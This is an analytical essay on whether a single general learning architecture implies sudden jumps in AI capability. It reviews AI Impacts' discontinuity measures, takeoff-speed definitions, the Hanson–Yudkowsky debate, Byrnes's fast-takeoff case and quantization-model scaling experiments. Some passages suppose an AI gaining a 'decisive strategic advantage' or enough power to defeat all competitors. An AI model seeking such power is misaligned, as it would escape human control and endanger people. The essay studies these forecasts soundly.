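# Does a unified cognitive architecture imply sudden jumps in AI capability?

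## Architecture, jumps and how each is defined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Researchers who try to forecast AGI disagree about when it will arrive and how suddenly. Some expect AI to become powerful abruptly, perhaps through a single discovery. Others expect it to improve gradually, though possibly fast, with many useful but weaker systems along the way.

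That disagreement often accompanies one about intelligence itself. People who think a single general algorithm produces most of human thought tend to expect an abrupt change once somebody finds it and runs it on enough hardware, while those who see intelligence as a large collection of skills tend to expect progress one skill at a time. Both inferences feel natural and are easy to make without noticing. Testing them requires fairly exact definitions of "single algorithm" and "abrupt".

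### One design or many

A *unified architecture* is one general design for learning or reasoning, through which a system acquires most cognitive skills. A *bundle of skills* is a system whose competence comes from many parts, each built or acquired separately.

People argue most about the human brain. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two views of it. On the "evolved modularity" view, the brain is a messy collection of mechanisms that evolution shaped for particular jobs. General learning, if it exists at all, happens in a few specific modules, and learning elsewhere only adapts existing algorithms. The "one learning algorithm" view is nearly the opposite. It grew out of the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple, uniform structure, which means it may also use the same learning procedure throughout.

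Real systems fall between these extremes. Even in the universal-learner view of the brain, the basal ganglia have a special role, learning to control the cortex somewhat as a processor controls a computer. A language model is a neural network that learns translation, arithmetic and programming through a single procedure, predicting the next piece of text, but these skills can appear at different times and fail independently. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so training on one did not improve play at the others.

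A system that seems unified can also be made of separate parts. An assistant sold as one product may be a language model connected to a search engine and an image generator. A conventional chess program combines a search routine with a method for evaluating positions, and often includes a library of openings and a table of solved endgames. So it is useful to ask how much of a system's competence comes from a shared design and how much from parts added for particular tasks.

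### Compute, loss and scaling laws

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. *Loss* is the model's average prediction error, so lower is better. For a language model it is usually the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. If the model gave that text a probability of one quarter, its loss on that item is about 1.39, and if it gave a probability of 1, the loss is 0.

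A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, data or model size grows. A common form is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$$

where $C$ is compute, $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ from earlier training runs. If $b$ were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase would remove about 11% of what remained. The constants belong to a particular design and training method, so a new architecture can have a different curve.

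### How to size a jump

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a *jump*, or discontinuity, as a single advance that moves a measure far beyond its past trend. AI Impacts expresses the size of a jump as the number of years that progress at the old rate would have taken to produce the same gain.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives a worked sum. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, progress had been running at 2 units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is a hundred years' worth of progress. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. In general,

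$$\text{size of jump} = \frac{\text{gain since the last record}}{\text{past gain per year}} - \text{years elapsed}.$$

AI Impacts calls a jump "moderate" if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress and "large" if it equals 100 years or more. It calls a jump "robust" when the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

Computer chess is a small example. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another and publishes their Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. AI Impacts reports a 2007 jump in the best program's rating equal to a bit over five years of progress. *Historic trends in chess AI*, a separate AI Impacts count of the same series, dates the jump to 2008 and puts it at four years. Both figures are below the ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

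Whether a jump occurred also depends on the curve the analyst fits to past data, so two people can agree on every data point and still disagree. Between 1637 and 1876 the Royal Navy's largest warships show eleven moderate jumps in tonnage and six in displacement if AI Impacts treats earlier growth as linear or exponential. If it treats growth as hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, none of these jumps reaches ten years, and the jump for the *Great Eastern*, a civilian steamship, falls from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

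AI Impacts sets aside jumps that come from counting the first item of a new type. The count goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress by this method. The first scooter of each brand produced such a jump, but we learn little about scooters from it.

### Fast progress without a jump

*Fast continuous progress* accelerates steeply but passes through every intermediate level. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of the researcher Tom Davidson's forecasting model, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away but the slope is still dangerously steep. Davidson predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them.

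A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could produce a curve like that. AI Impacts notes that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though people living through it might find the difference hard to see.

Forecasters use the word *takeoff* for the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to far exceeding human ability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define the speed of takeoff as the time between the first roughly human-level AI and AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs lasting decades or centuries as slow, months or years as moderate, and minutes to days as fast. These definitions measure how long takeoff lasts, not whether anything broke with its past trend.

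Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, instead defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's current rate. Bostrom would call Christiano's slow takeoff moderate, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from the word "slow".

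Christiano's test does not detect jumps either, because it can classify steady exponential growth in AI output as a slow or a fast takeoff, depending on the growth rate. A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a simple economy in which AI output adds to human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI goes from equalling human output to three times it, which takes the total from 2 units to 4. Over the previous four years AI had grown from almost nothing to 1 unit, so with some ordinary human growth the total had already doubled once, and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. The previous four years added little more than that eighth, so the takeoff counts as fast.

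### Smooth against compute, abrupt against the calendar

Whether progress looks smooth or abrupt can also depend on the graph's horizontal axis. Suppose a program's score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. Compute has grown tenfold every five years, so the score has gained 2 points a year. Then a company trains a version with a thousand times the compute of the year before. The score rises by 30 points in one year, which would have taken 15 years at the earlier rate, so it counts as a 14-year jump under AI Impacts' method. If the scores are plotted against compute instead of time, the new score still falls exactly on the earlier trend line.

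Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the chess ratings. Around 2008, the Swedish association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz machine with 256 MB of memory to a 2.4 GHz machine with 2 GB. At the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, topped its list. Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, tried to separate the effects of the two changes in a 2013 report that AI Impacts quotes. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, which suggests a sizeable hardware effect. But two other rating lists also rose sharply then without changing their hardware, so better software must account for part of the gain.

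Chess also allows a rough conversion between the two axes. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the hardware overhang in chess at about ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute. An *overhang* is a stock of unused inputs, such as chips or data, that a new method can exploit at once. The method can then bring a large gain in a short time without anyone building more hardware first.

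### Which measure is supposed to jump

AI Impacts finds that nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per unit of weight. It finds no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, though it calls the evidence weak. Results for communications also depend on the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a 2,085-year jump in how fast a short message could cross the ocean. But AI Impacts finds no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015 in the product of bandwidth and distance, a standard engineering measure of telecommunications performance.

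AI capability can also be measured in several ways, and the measures can change at different rates. Loss may fall gradually while a test score jumps. For example, a problem might need ten correct steps in a row and give no credit for partial answers. If the steps succeed or fail independently, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 95% lifts the score from about 11% to about 60%. Economic value depends on further conditions, since a system that does most of a job may save little money if a person still has to check all of it.

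Power over rivals depends on the gap between competitors. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91%. A program exactly on the long-run trend can hold such a lead if its opponent is several years out of date. One fear about a jump is that it would give one party a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. AI Impacts suggests that gaining such an advantage arguably requires some large discontinuity. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thinks somebody could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that this is less likely.

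Anyone forecasting a jump therefore needs to say which measure will jump. AI Impacts argues for broad measures, because if a new AI system had a trait that could revolutionize the economy, the change ought to appear in things people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That seems right to me as a test of importance, but broad measures also depend on how quickly people adopt a system, so they may show a sudden change in capability late.

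### The dispute so far

The modern argument began in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Hanson opened with the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the first computer mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s, hoping that better tools would help them build even better ones. Hanson argued that the team displaced nobody because most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, on top of a few key ones.

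Hanson also listed conditions under which one competitor would pull far ahead of the rest. One of them, "lumpy design", is close to the question about architecture. It means that quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones. Yudkowsky accepted the list but focused mostly on how differently the competitors are built, how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement, and how early wins compound. The debate therefore included claims about both the design of a mind and feedback from the start.

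In February 2018, Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that change would be gradual. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the real thing, so cruder AGI should come first and transform the world before better versions arrive. On the same day, Grace announced AI Impacts' collection of arguments for sudden progress, none of which she found very compelling. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question at length in late 2021. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, the leading gradualist, still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, restated the case for abrupt change, arguing that the human cortex has a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack.

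Byrnes makes a claim about architecture and then one about speed, and a critic could accept the first and reject the second. Does a jump follow if most cognitive skill comes from one design, and is a jump ruled out if that skill comes from many separate parts?

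## The argument from one algorithm to a sudden takeoff

The shortest argument for a jump is based on simplicity, and AI Impacts gives it under the heading "One algorithm". If a technology is simple, people might discover it in a few steps, perhaps only one. If it is also valuable, each step should bring a large gain on some measure that matters. So if intelligence is simple, its discovery should produce a jump.

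Suppose AI would need another 60 years at its past rate of progress to match people at most work. If three discoveries produce all of that progress, each is worth 20 years on average, which is twice AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate jump. If 6,000 small improvements produce it, each is worth less than four days on average.

People have several reasons for suspecting that intelligence is simple. Intelligence evolved fairly quickly. The kinds of thinking that Go requires might be enough for a large class of intellectual work. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, might already be the algorithm and need only more hardware and some adjustment. We might expect a jump when somebody finds the algorithm, but if researchers already have it, the remaining work is probably building enough hardware to run it, which people have usually expected to bring continuous progress.

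AI Impacts considers the argument weak, because society has invented many simple things and jumps are rare. It would find the argument compelling if there were both a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, even among inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Most of the debate has been about whether intelligence is that simple.

### Architecture and content

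Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether a mind's power comes mainly from its architecture or its content. Issawiki's *Architecture*, a page that collects passages from the debate, quotes a summary of Hanson's usage, in which "content" means a system's small modular features and "architecture" means its most important and least modular ones.

Yudkowsky thought that "intelligence is mostly about architecture", and that architecture is mostly about deep insights. His standard example was the Bayes net, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, which lets a program reason from evidence to causes. He thought intelligence meant being able to learn many things rather than already knowing them. A well-designed AI could therefore, he argued, start with a small group of programmers as teachers and later get most of its knowledge from data online.

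Hanson thought progress comes mostly from steadily accumulating content, with an occasional change of architecture. His example was Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team entered commonsense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had earlier built Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever made. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that architecture is overrated, and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found this reasonable and pointed out that it would make a sudden takeoff from a new architecture less plausible.

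Yudkowsky replied that Cyc knew almost nothing. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. He said the chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, while Cyc could perhaps count and check some simple logic. He added that he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. Hanson answered that the same substitution would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation, so it was a poor test of the knowledge conversation depends on.

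In 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one new city suddenly dominate the world, because a city works well mostly by getting many details right. He thought minds were similar, with so many interdependent parts that they improve best gradually. When he and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011, Yudkowsky guessed that people needed about ten more insights as big as Bayes nets to understand intelligence, "definitely not one" and not a thousand.

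Hanson did not deny that such insights exist. In his summary of that debate, *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011), he wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered ones are. He had argued earlier that the brain's visible flaws show there is room for better architecture, but do not show how easily anyone will find many powerful improvements. A commenter answering Hanson under *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, one of Yudkowsky's posts, similarly wrote that whether compact insights exist is a very different question from whether people will get them in a reasonable time, and how large a group it will take.

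I think Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions are closer than they look, because "architecture" can mean either the procedure that does the learning or the mind that results. A short learning procedure can fill a system with an enormous amount of messy content. Hanson could then be right that a mature mind's competence lies in that content, while Yudkowsky is right that a short procedure produced it. Issawiki also makes this distinction and quotes a remark that Hanson's argument needs there to be "no master trick" for learning content, though even a master trick could work slowly.

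Yudkowsky also had reasons besides architecture to expect a sudden takeoff. In a post called "Hard Takeoff", he suggested that general intelligence might be like a machine that "becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added", though he called the evidence for this, from human evolution, only a light suggestion. He also argued that there was a hardware overhang. Processors ran at about two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second at best, but nobody knew how to use the processors for thinking. Somebody who got AI right could suddenly speed up high-grade thought. He considered self-improvement the biggest factor, but "nowhere near being the only" one.

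### Byrnes's version

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the argument in much more detail and includes numerical estimates. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to have what he calls the "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

Byrnes begins with the "one learning algorithm" view of the human cortex. A reader who doubts that view can consider the whole brain instead. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and humans invented farming, science and rockets with that one design, unmodified. A person doesn't need a new kind of brain to take up industrial design, and Byrnes expects one AI design to be similarly flexible.

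Byrnes next argues that nobody has discovered this core. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's six or so layers do, and simulations based on them are toy models with no modern practical use. He also believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, however much developers extend them, though he does not defend that belief in the post. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all areas.

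He then argues that the new AI will need very little training compute. He guesses that one consumer gaming GPU could train a system from scratch to human level and then run it at human speed. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. He takes GPT-4 as the reference, at $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so the new system would need about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Training might take many months on a single gaming GPU, but he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish in perhaps a couple of weeks.

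Byrnes also estimates that only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate a system that is "seemingly irrelevant" to AGI from superintelligence. Such a system is not yet visibly intelligent, does not help with AI research and does not open up large new commercial opportunities, though it might beat a few benchmarks and have some profitable niche uses. He contrasts this estimate with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which he says the same progress takes millions of person-years.

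From these claims, Byrnes infers a takeoff of zero to two years. The upper figures of 30 person-years and two years are consistent, since fifteen researchers can do that much work in that time. At the lower end, a single training run crosses both thresholds, perhaps within the same week. Byrnes does not know when the new kind of AI will appear, but says "probably 5 to 25 years".

None of this requires AI to improve itself. Byrnes explains why with a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

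$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In scenarios like *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high and rising, but AI labour makes optimization power rise even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low from the first impressive system to superintelligence, so an ordinary research effort would be enough to make the transition quick, and self-improvement would only shorten it further.

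### Why the short argument fails

The premise that most cognitive skill comes from one design does not, by itself, imply that AI capability will jump. Researchers could have found that design twenty years ago and steadily increased its compute ever since, with its loss following a scaling law. The same design would then learn every skill, but AI would improve smoothly.

The design in this example could fit on one page, so assuming that the design is simple does not help the argument. A unified design also need not be simple, since one learning system could acquire every skill and still depend on thousands of finely tuned details. Simplicity might reduce the number of discoveries people need, but performance can still rise slowly after the last one.

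A valid argument needs something like the following premises:

1. The architecture is still missing, and existing systems are not about to match it by other means.
2. Its first useful version is near full strength, so researchers have little left to improve.
3. The compute, data and learning time it needs are ready.
4. A little more input carries it across the human range, the span of performance from a weak to the best human at a task.
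5. The gain shows in a broad measure that people were already trying to raise.

If all five are true, progress on the broad measure before the discovery comes only from older systems. The new design already works nearly as well as it ever will, developers can train it at once, and a small amount of extra input lets it outperform the best people. The measure then rises in one advance by an amount that would have taken the older systems many years.

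The argument needs all of these premises. If researchers already have the architecture, its contribution is already part of the trend. If the first useful version is crude, people will use it, improve it and adopt the better versions as they arrive. If the inputs are not ready, progress may have to wait for new chip factories, or for the system to spend years learning. If crossing the human range takes a lot of resources, people will see AI at the level of a mediocre professional, then a good one, before anything better appears.

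The gain also has to appear in a measure that matters. As AI Impacts points out, the first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, so flying machines were wide from the start. But that plane did not fly very far, fast or high.

The premises also depend on one another. Copying can amplify a jump, but only if the new system is already far better than what it replaces. A developer who has trained one AGI could soon run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts compares this to releasing a new audio player. Millions of computers can run it, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

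### Which premises Byrnes supplies

Byrnes states the first premise openly. His claim that the core is undiscovered matters, but so does his prediction about language models, because if they reached superintelligence first, a better architecture might add only a few months of progress to the trend.

Byrnes also says that the first useful version will be near full strength. He argues that any obstacle to superintelligence would already have kept the system from becoming useful, so most of the work comes before anyone is impressed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replies that a weaker version of the new design would come first, possibly combined with language models. Byrnes says the main reason for his low estimate of research effort is the "simple(ish) core". This estimate is the part of his argument that relies most on the bare inference from one algorithm to a sudden takeoff.

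Byrnes gives explicit figures for compute and learning time but leaves his assumptions about data mostly unstated. He says the new AI will not learn by imitating human text, as language models do, and will have to work its way up to human-level understanding. To do that, it will need an environment to learn from, and his argument depends on a suitable one being available.

He explicitly states the premise about the human range, that a system able to reach human-level understanding could surpass it with a trivial amount of extra research and more training time.

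Byrnes leaves the premise about a broad measure mostly implicit. He is interested in whether an AI could gain enough power to defeat all its competitors, and he does not measure the jump against a past trend. He does predict that nobody will deploy the new AI widely before superintelligence, and he rejects Christiano's forecast that world output will first double over four years. This matters most if takeoff lasts the full two years. Progress inside the laboratory might then be fast but continuous, while economic statistics showed almost nothing until a jump at the end.

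### The premises do not come from unity

Unity describes how a system acquires its skills, whereas the five premises concern what people have already discovered, how well a first version works, which inputs are available, how much improvement those inputs produce and what people measure. A unified design could lack any of these properties, and a bundle of skills could have equivalents of most of them.

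| Premise | How it could fail for one design | What a bundle could have instead |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture is missing | Researchers already use the design and improve it every year | Every skill is ready except one that the job cannot do without |
| The first useful version is near full strength | The first version learns poorly and takes decades to refine | Engineers have already refined the other parts in earlier products |
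| Compute, data and learning time are ready | The design needs more chips than exist | The parts run on ordinary computers and only need connecting |
| A little more input crosses the human range | Each small gain takes ten times more compute | The other parts are already better than people, so fixing the weak part is enough |
| The gain shows in a broad measure | The early gains are in tasks that nobody pays for | The system can suddenly do a whole job, and a firm's costs fall |

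The human range is probably the hardest for a bundle to match. More compute can improve many of a general learner's skills at once, but it may not improve a part that engineers wrote by hand. The bundle's other parts would already need to be well ahead.

Hanson's explanation of human success shows how a threshold could exist without a new architecture. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he attributes our lead over chimpanzees to accumulated culture, helped by language, free hands and a wider range. He thinks culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and that we don't need a big architectural advantage to explain why humans came to dominate.

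## How a single general learner can improve smoothly

A unified learner's average performance will rise smoothly if every skill improves a little at a time. It can also rise smoothly if the learner acquires each skill abruptly, as long as it acquires them at different times and no single skill contributes much to the average. The second case deserves more attention because people who expect jumps often point to abilities that language models seemed to acquire suddenly.

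### How small steps add up to a curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to explain why loss falls so predictably with scale when particular abilities sometimes appear only above a certain size. Their model makes three assumptions:

1. What a network must learn comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. A piece might be a fact or a procedure such as adding two numbers, and the network has either learned it or not.
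2. Some pieces help with more predictions than others, and the network learns the most useful ones first.
3. The frequency with which predictions need each piece follows a power law.

"Skill" will do as a name for these pieces. Number the skills from the most frequently needed down, and let $p_k$ be the share of predictions that need skill $k$. The third assumption then says that

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(1+a)}}{\zeta(1+a)}, \qquad \zeta(1+a) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k^{-(1+a)}.$$

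The exponent $a$ is a positive number that determines how quickly skills become rare, and dividing by $\zeta(1+a)$ makes the shares add up to 1. For simplicity, each prediction needs exactly one skill.

After the network has learned the first $n$ skills, the share of predictions it still gets wrong for lack of a skill is the sum of all the later terms. An integral approximates that sum well:

$$U(n) = \sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \frac{1}{\zeta(1+a)}\int_n^\infty x^{-(1+a)}\,dx = \frac{n^{-a}}{a\,\zeta(1+a)}.$$

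So the unlearned share falls roughly as $n^{-a}$. If learning a skill lowers the loss on the predictions that need it by a fixed amount, average loss above its floor follows the same power law. This is the usual form of a scaling law, even though each skill in the model is either fully learned or not learned at all.

With $a = 1$, the constant $\zeta(2)$ is about 1.645. Summing the terms exactly shows that 5.8% of uses remain unlearned after 10 skills, 0.6% after 100 and 0.06% after 1,000. When the network learns skill 100, its performance on that skill goes from nothing to complete, but its average performance rises by only about 0.006 percentage points because only about 0.006% of predictions need that skill. The change is dramatic on a test of that skill alone, but detecting it in the average would require very precise measurements.

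The steps also shrink relative to what remains to be learned. Dividing $p_n$ by $U(n)$ gives roughly $a/n$, so with $a = 1$ the hundredth skill removes about 1% of the remaining gap and the thousandth about 0.1%. The start of the curve is much less smooth, because when $a = 1$ the first skill accounts for 61% of uses and the second for 15%.

Michaud and colleagues relate skills to resources by assuming that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. A network twice as large can then hold twice as many skills, and the loss above the floor falls as $N^{-a}$ for $N$ parameters. For data, they assume that a network needs at least $\tau$ examples of a skill to learn it. A dataset of $D$ examples contains about $Dp_k$ examples of skill $k$, so the last skill learned is the skill $n$ for which $Dp_n = \tau$. This gives $n \propto D^{1/(1+a)}$, and the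 unlearned share falls as $D^{-a/(1+a)}$. When $a = 1$, a hundred times the data lets the network learn ten times as many skills and reduces the loss above the floor to about a tenth of its previous value.

### Networks that learn parity

Michaud and colleagues then built an artificial task with skills they could count. A network receives a string of zeros and ones. The first 500 bits specify which of 500 subtasks to do, and the other 100 contain the data. Each subtask has its own hidden set of three data bits, and the network has to determine whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. This is called a sparse parity problem. It suits the purpose because a network that has found only two of the three bits still does no better than chance.

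They set $a = 0.4$, which makes the most common subtask about a third of the data and the rarest about one example in 17,000. They trained small networks with one layer of units between input and output, varying the number of units from 10 to 500 and the number of training examples from 10,000 to 5 million. On each subtask, loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped, and the drops came at different times. Average loss over the 500 subtasks fell smoothly, close to the power laws the model predicts. The results for network size were noisier than those for data, possibly because a network's random starting weights affect which subtasks it learns.

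In a similar experiment, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 parity tasks, each depending on two hidden bits. The drop in average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop on the median task. The network generally learned common tasks earlier than rare ones, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between a task's frequency and the time of learning.

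Neither experiment explains why a network should learn a skill suddenly in the first place. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, offer an explanation simple enough to solve on paper. In their model, the strength of skill $k$ is a product of two adjustable numbers, $u_k v_k$, which stand for two layers of a network. Training changes each number at a rate proportional to the other. While both are tiny, neither moves much. As they grow they speed each other up, until the skill is nearly complete and there is little error left to correct. If full strength is 1, the strength at time $t$ is

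$$R_k(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{R_k(0)} - 1\right)e^{-c\,p_k t}},$$

where $R_k(0)$ is the strength at the start and $c$ depends on the training set-up.

If a skill starts at a millionth of full strength, it takes 11.6 units of time to reach 10% and only 4.4 more to reach 90%, where one unit is $1/(c\,p_k)$. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this with a model that has one adjustable number per skill. That model starts learning at once and gradually slows. The delay and the sudden rise therefore come from having layers, which every deep network has.

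The formula also shows why different skills arrive at different times. A skill that is half as common takes twice as long, so with $a = 0.6$ the fifth skill takes about 13 times as long as the first.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues checked the model against a two-layer network learning five parity skills with $a = 0.6$. They fitted one constant to a network that learned a single skill, then used that constant to predict when the five skills would appear in training. They did the same for data, with a constant of 800 examples per skill, and for network size, with a constant of four hidden units per skill. The predictions matched when skills began to appear, but the real network took longer to finish learning them because each skill used several hidden units that learned at different speeds. A small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, also learned the skills at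 times that followed the predicted power law.

This is good evidence that one learner can acquire individual skills abruptly while its average performance improves smoothly. It is weaker evidence about language, because the experimenters chose power-law frequencies for the tasks and made every answer depend on exactly one task. The solvable model also has the skills built in, so training only strengthens them, whereas a real network must first discover them.

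### Language models

Michaud and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pythia, a set of openly available language models that differ mainly in size. Across the first six models they used, average loss fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.083. If their theory applies to language, that exponent is $a$, and the value of 1 used above is only an illustration. With such a small exponent, rare skills account for far more of what the model has to learn:

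| Skills learned | Unlearned share, $a = 1$ | Last skill's contribution, $a = 1$ | Unlearned share, $a = 0.083$ | Last skill's contribution, $a = 0.083$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.6 points | 78% | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006 points | 65% | 0.05 points |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.00006 points | 54% | 0.004 points |

Progress in the right-hand columns is much slower but no less smooth. The first skill accounts for only 8% of uses, and the hundredth removes less than a thousandth of the remaining gap.

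The individual predictions fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues found some pieces of text on which loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most, loss improved at several sizes. They suggest that these predictions depend on many skills that each help a little, but admit that an underlying gradual process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run for each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

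"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also looked for the skills directly. It took 10,000 predictions that the smallest model got right and grouped those that would push the model's weights in similar directions during training. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of predictions that continue a sequence of numbers. Ranked from largest to smallest, the group sizes fell as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The paper puts the uncertainty of this measurement at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but doesn't strongly support it.

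*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* searches for sudden changes during training itself. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) point out that one prediction can benefit from several skills, so even the loss curve for a single prediction may be an average that hides the individual skills. Their method splits each change in loss into parts according to the direction in which the network's weights moved, then groups predictions whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

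They first trained a small network to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate the skill of carrying a one. Only 51% of the examples in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97% when they split the loss by direction. Next they trained a language model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and found groups that matched points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Some of these groups showed sudden changes along one direction while the ordinary loss on the same words stayed smooth.

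They date each hidden breakthrough to the point where the curve accelerates most, but every curve has such a point, even a gentle one. Their count therefore shows only that some groups speed up after the ordinary loss has levelled off. The evidence that the changes are sharp comes from the shape of the plotted curves. Their language model is also tiny by current standards, and the method would have to use less computation to work on large ones.

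*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes instead that networks learn the pieces gradually and in parallel. Research on real language models has not settled which account is right. The difference has limited bearing on the question about jumps, because an average of many gradual improvements is also smooth.

There is better evidence that language models learn skills in a regular order. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks at many points in training. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The models learned copying early, then simple changes to words, then translation and tasks that combine several steps. The order was similar even between models trained on different data, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.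 They did not measure how suddenly each skill appeared. Their checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens (pieces of text) apart, so they could not tell a sudden gain from one that took several billion tokens.

### When the average would jump after all

Skill 100 has a small effect on the average because, in the model, every late skill has a small share of uses and learning one skill doesn't change the others. If either condition fails, the average can jump.

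If a fifth of all predictions needed the same skill, learning it would raise the average by 20 points. This probably does happen early in training, since a few basic patterns account for much of ordinary text. Such jumps are less likely later, because the network has the most opportunity to learn the skills that help with the most predictions. A skill needed that often would remain unlearned late in training only if it were unusually difficult or the learner could not acquire it at all.

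Alternatively, many skills might depend on the same missing piece. If $a = 1$ again and every skill after the tenth needs a piece that the network lacks, the average stalls with 5.8% of uses unlearned. If the network then acquires that piece and skills 11 to 1,000 all start working at the same time, the unlearned share falls to 0.06%. This gain of 5.7 percentage points is over 900 times the gain when the network acquired skill 100 alone.

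Minniti and colleagues built a small version of this situation. They gave a network 32 tasks, each combining a private parity with a parity that the tasks shared. When the private parity was 0, the answer was always 1, and when it was 1, the answer depended on the shared parity. A network that had learned only the private parity could therefore answer half the cases with certainty and had to guess the rest. Loss on one task dropped to exactly this halfway level, stayed there, and then collapsed when the network learned the shared parity. If all 32 tasks had been at that level at the time, the average loss would have collapsed too.

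Something similar may happen in language models. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) studies BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. In ordinary training, BERT's use of context seemed to improve at every length simultaneously. When the experimenters suppressed the grammatical structure that normally forms in the model's attention, the improvements came one after another and the loss declined far more gradually. But they saved the model less often during the relevant part of the ordinary run, so the improvements may only have looked simultaneous.

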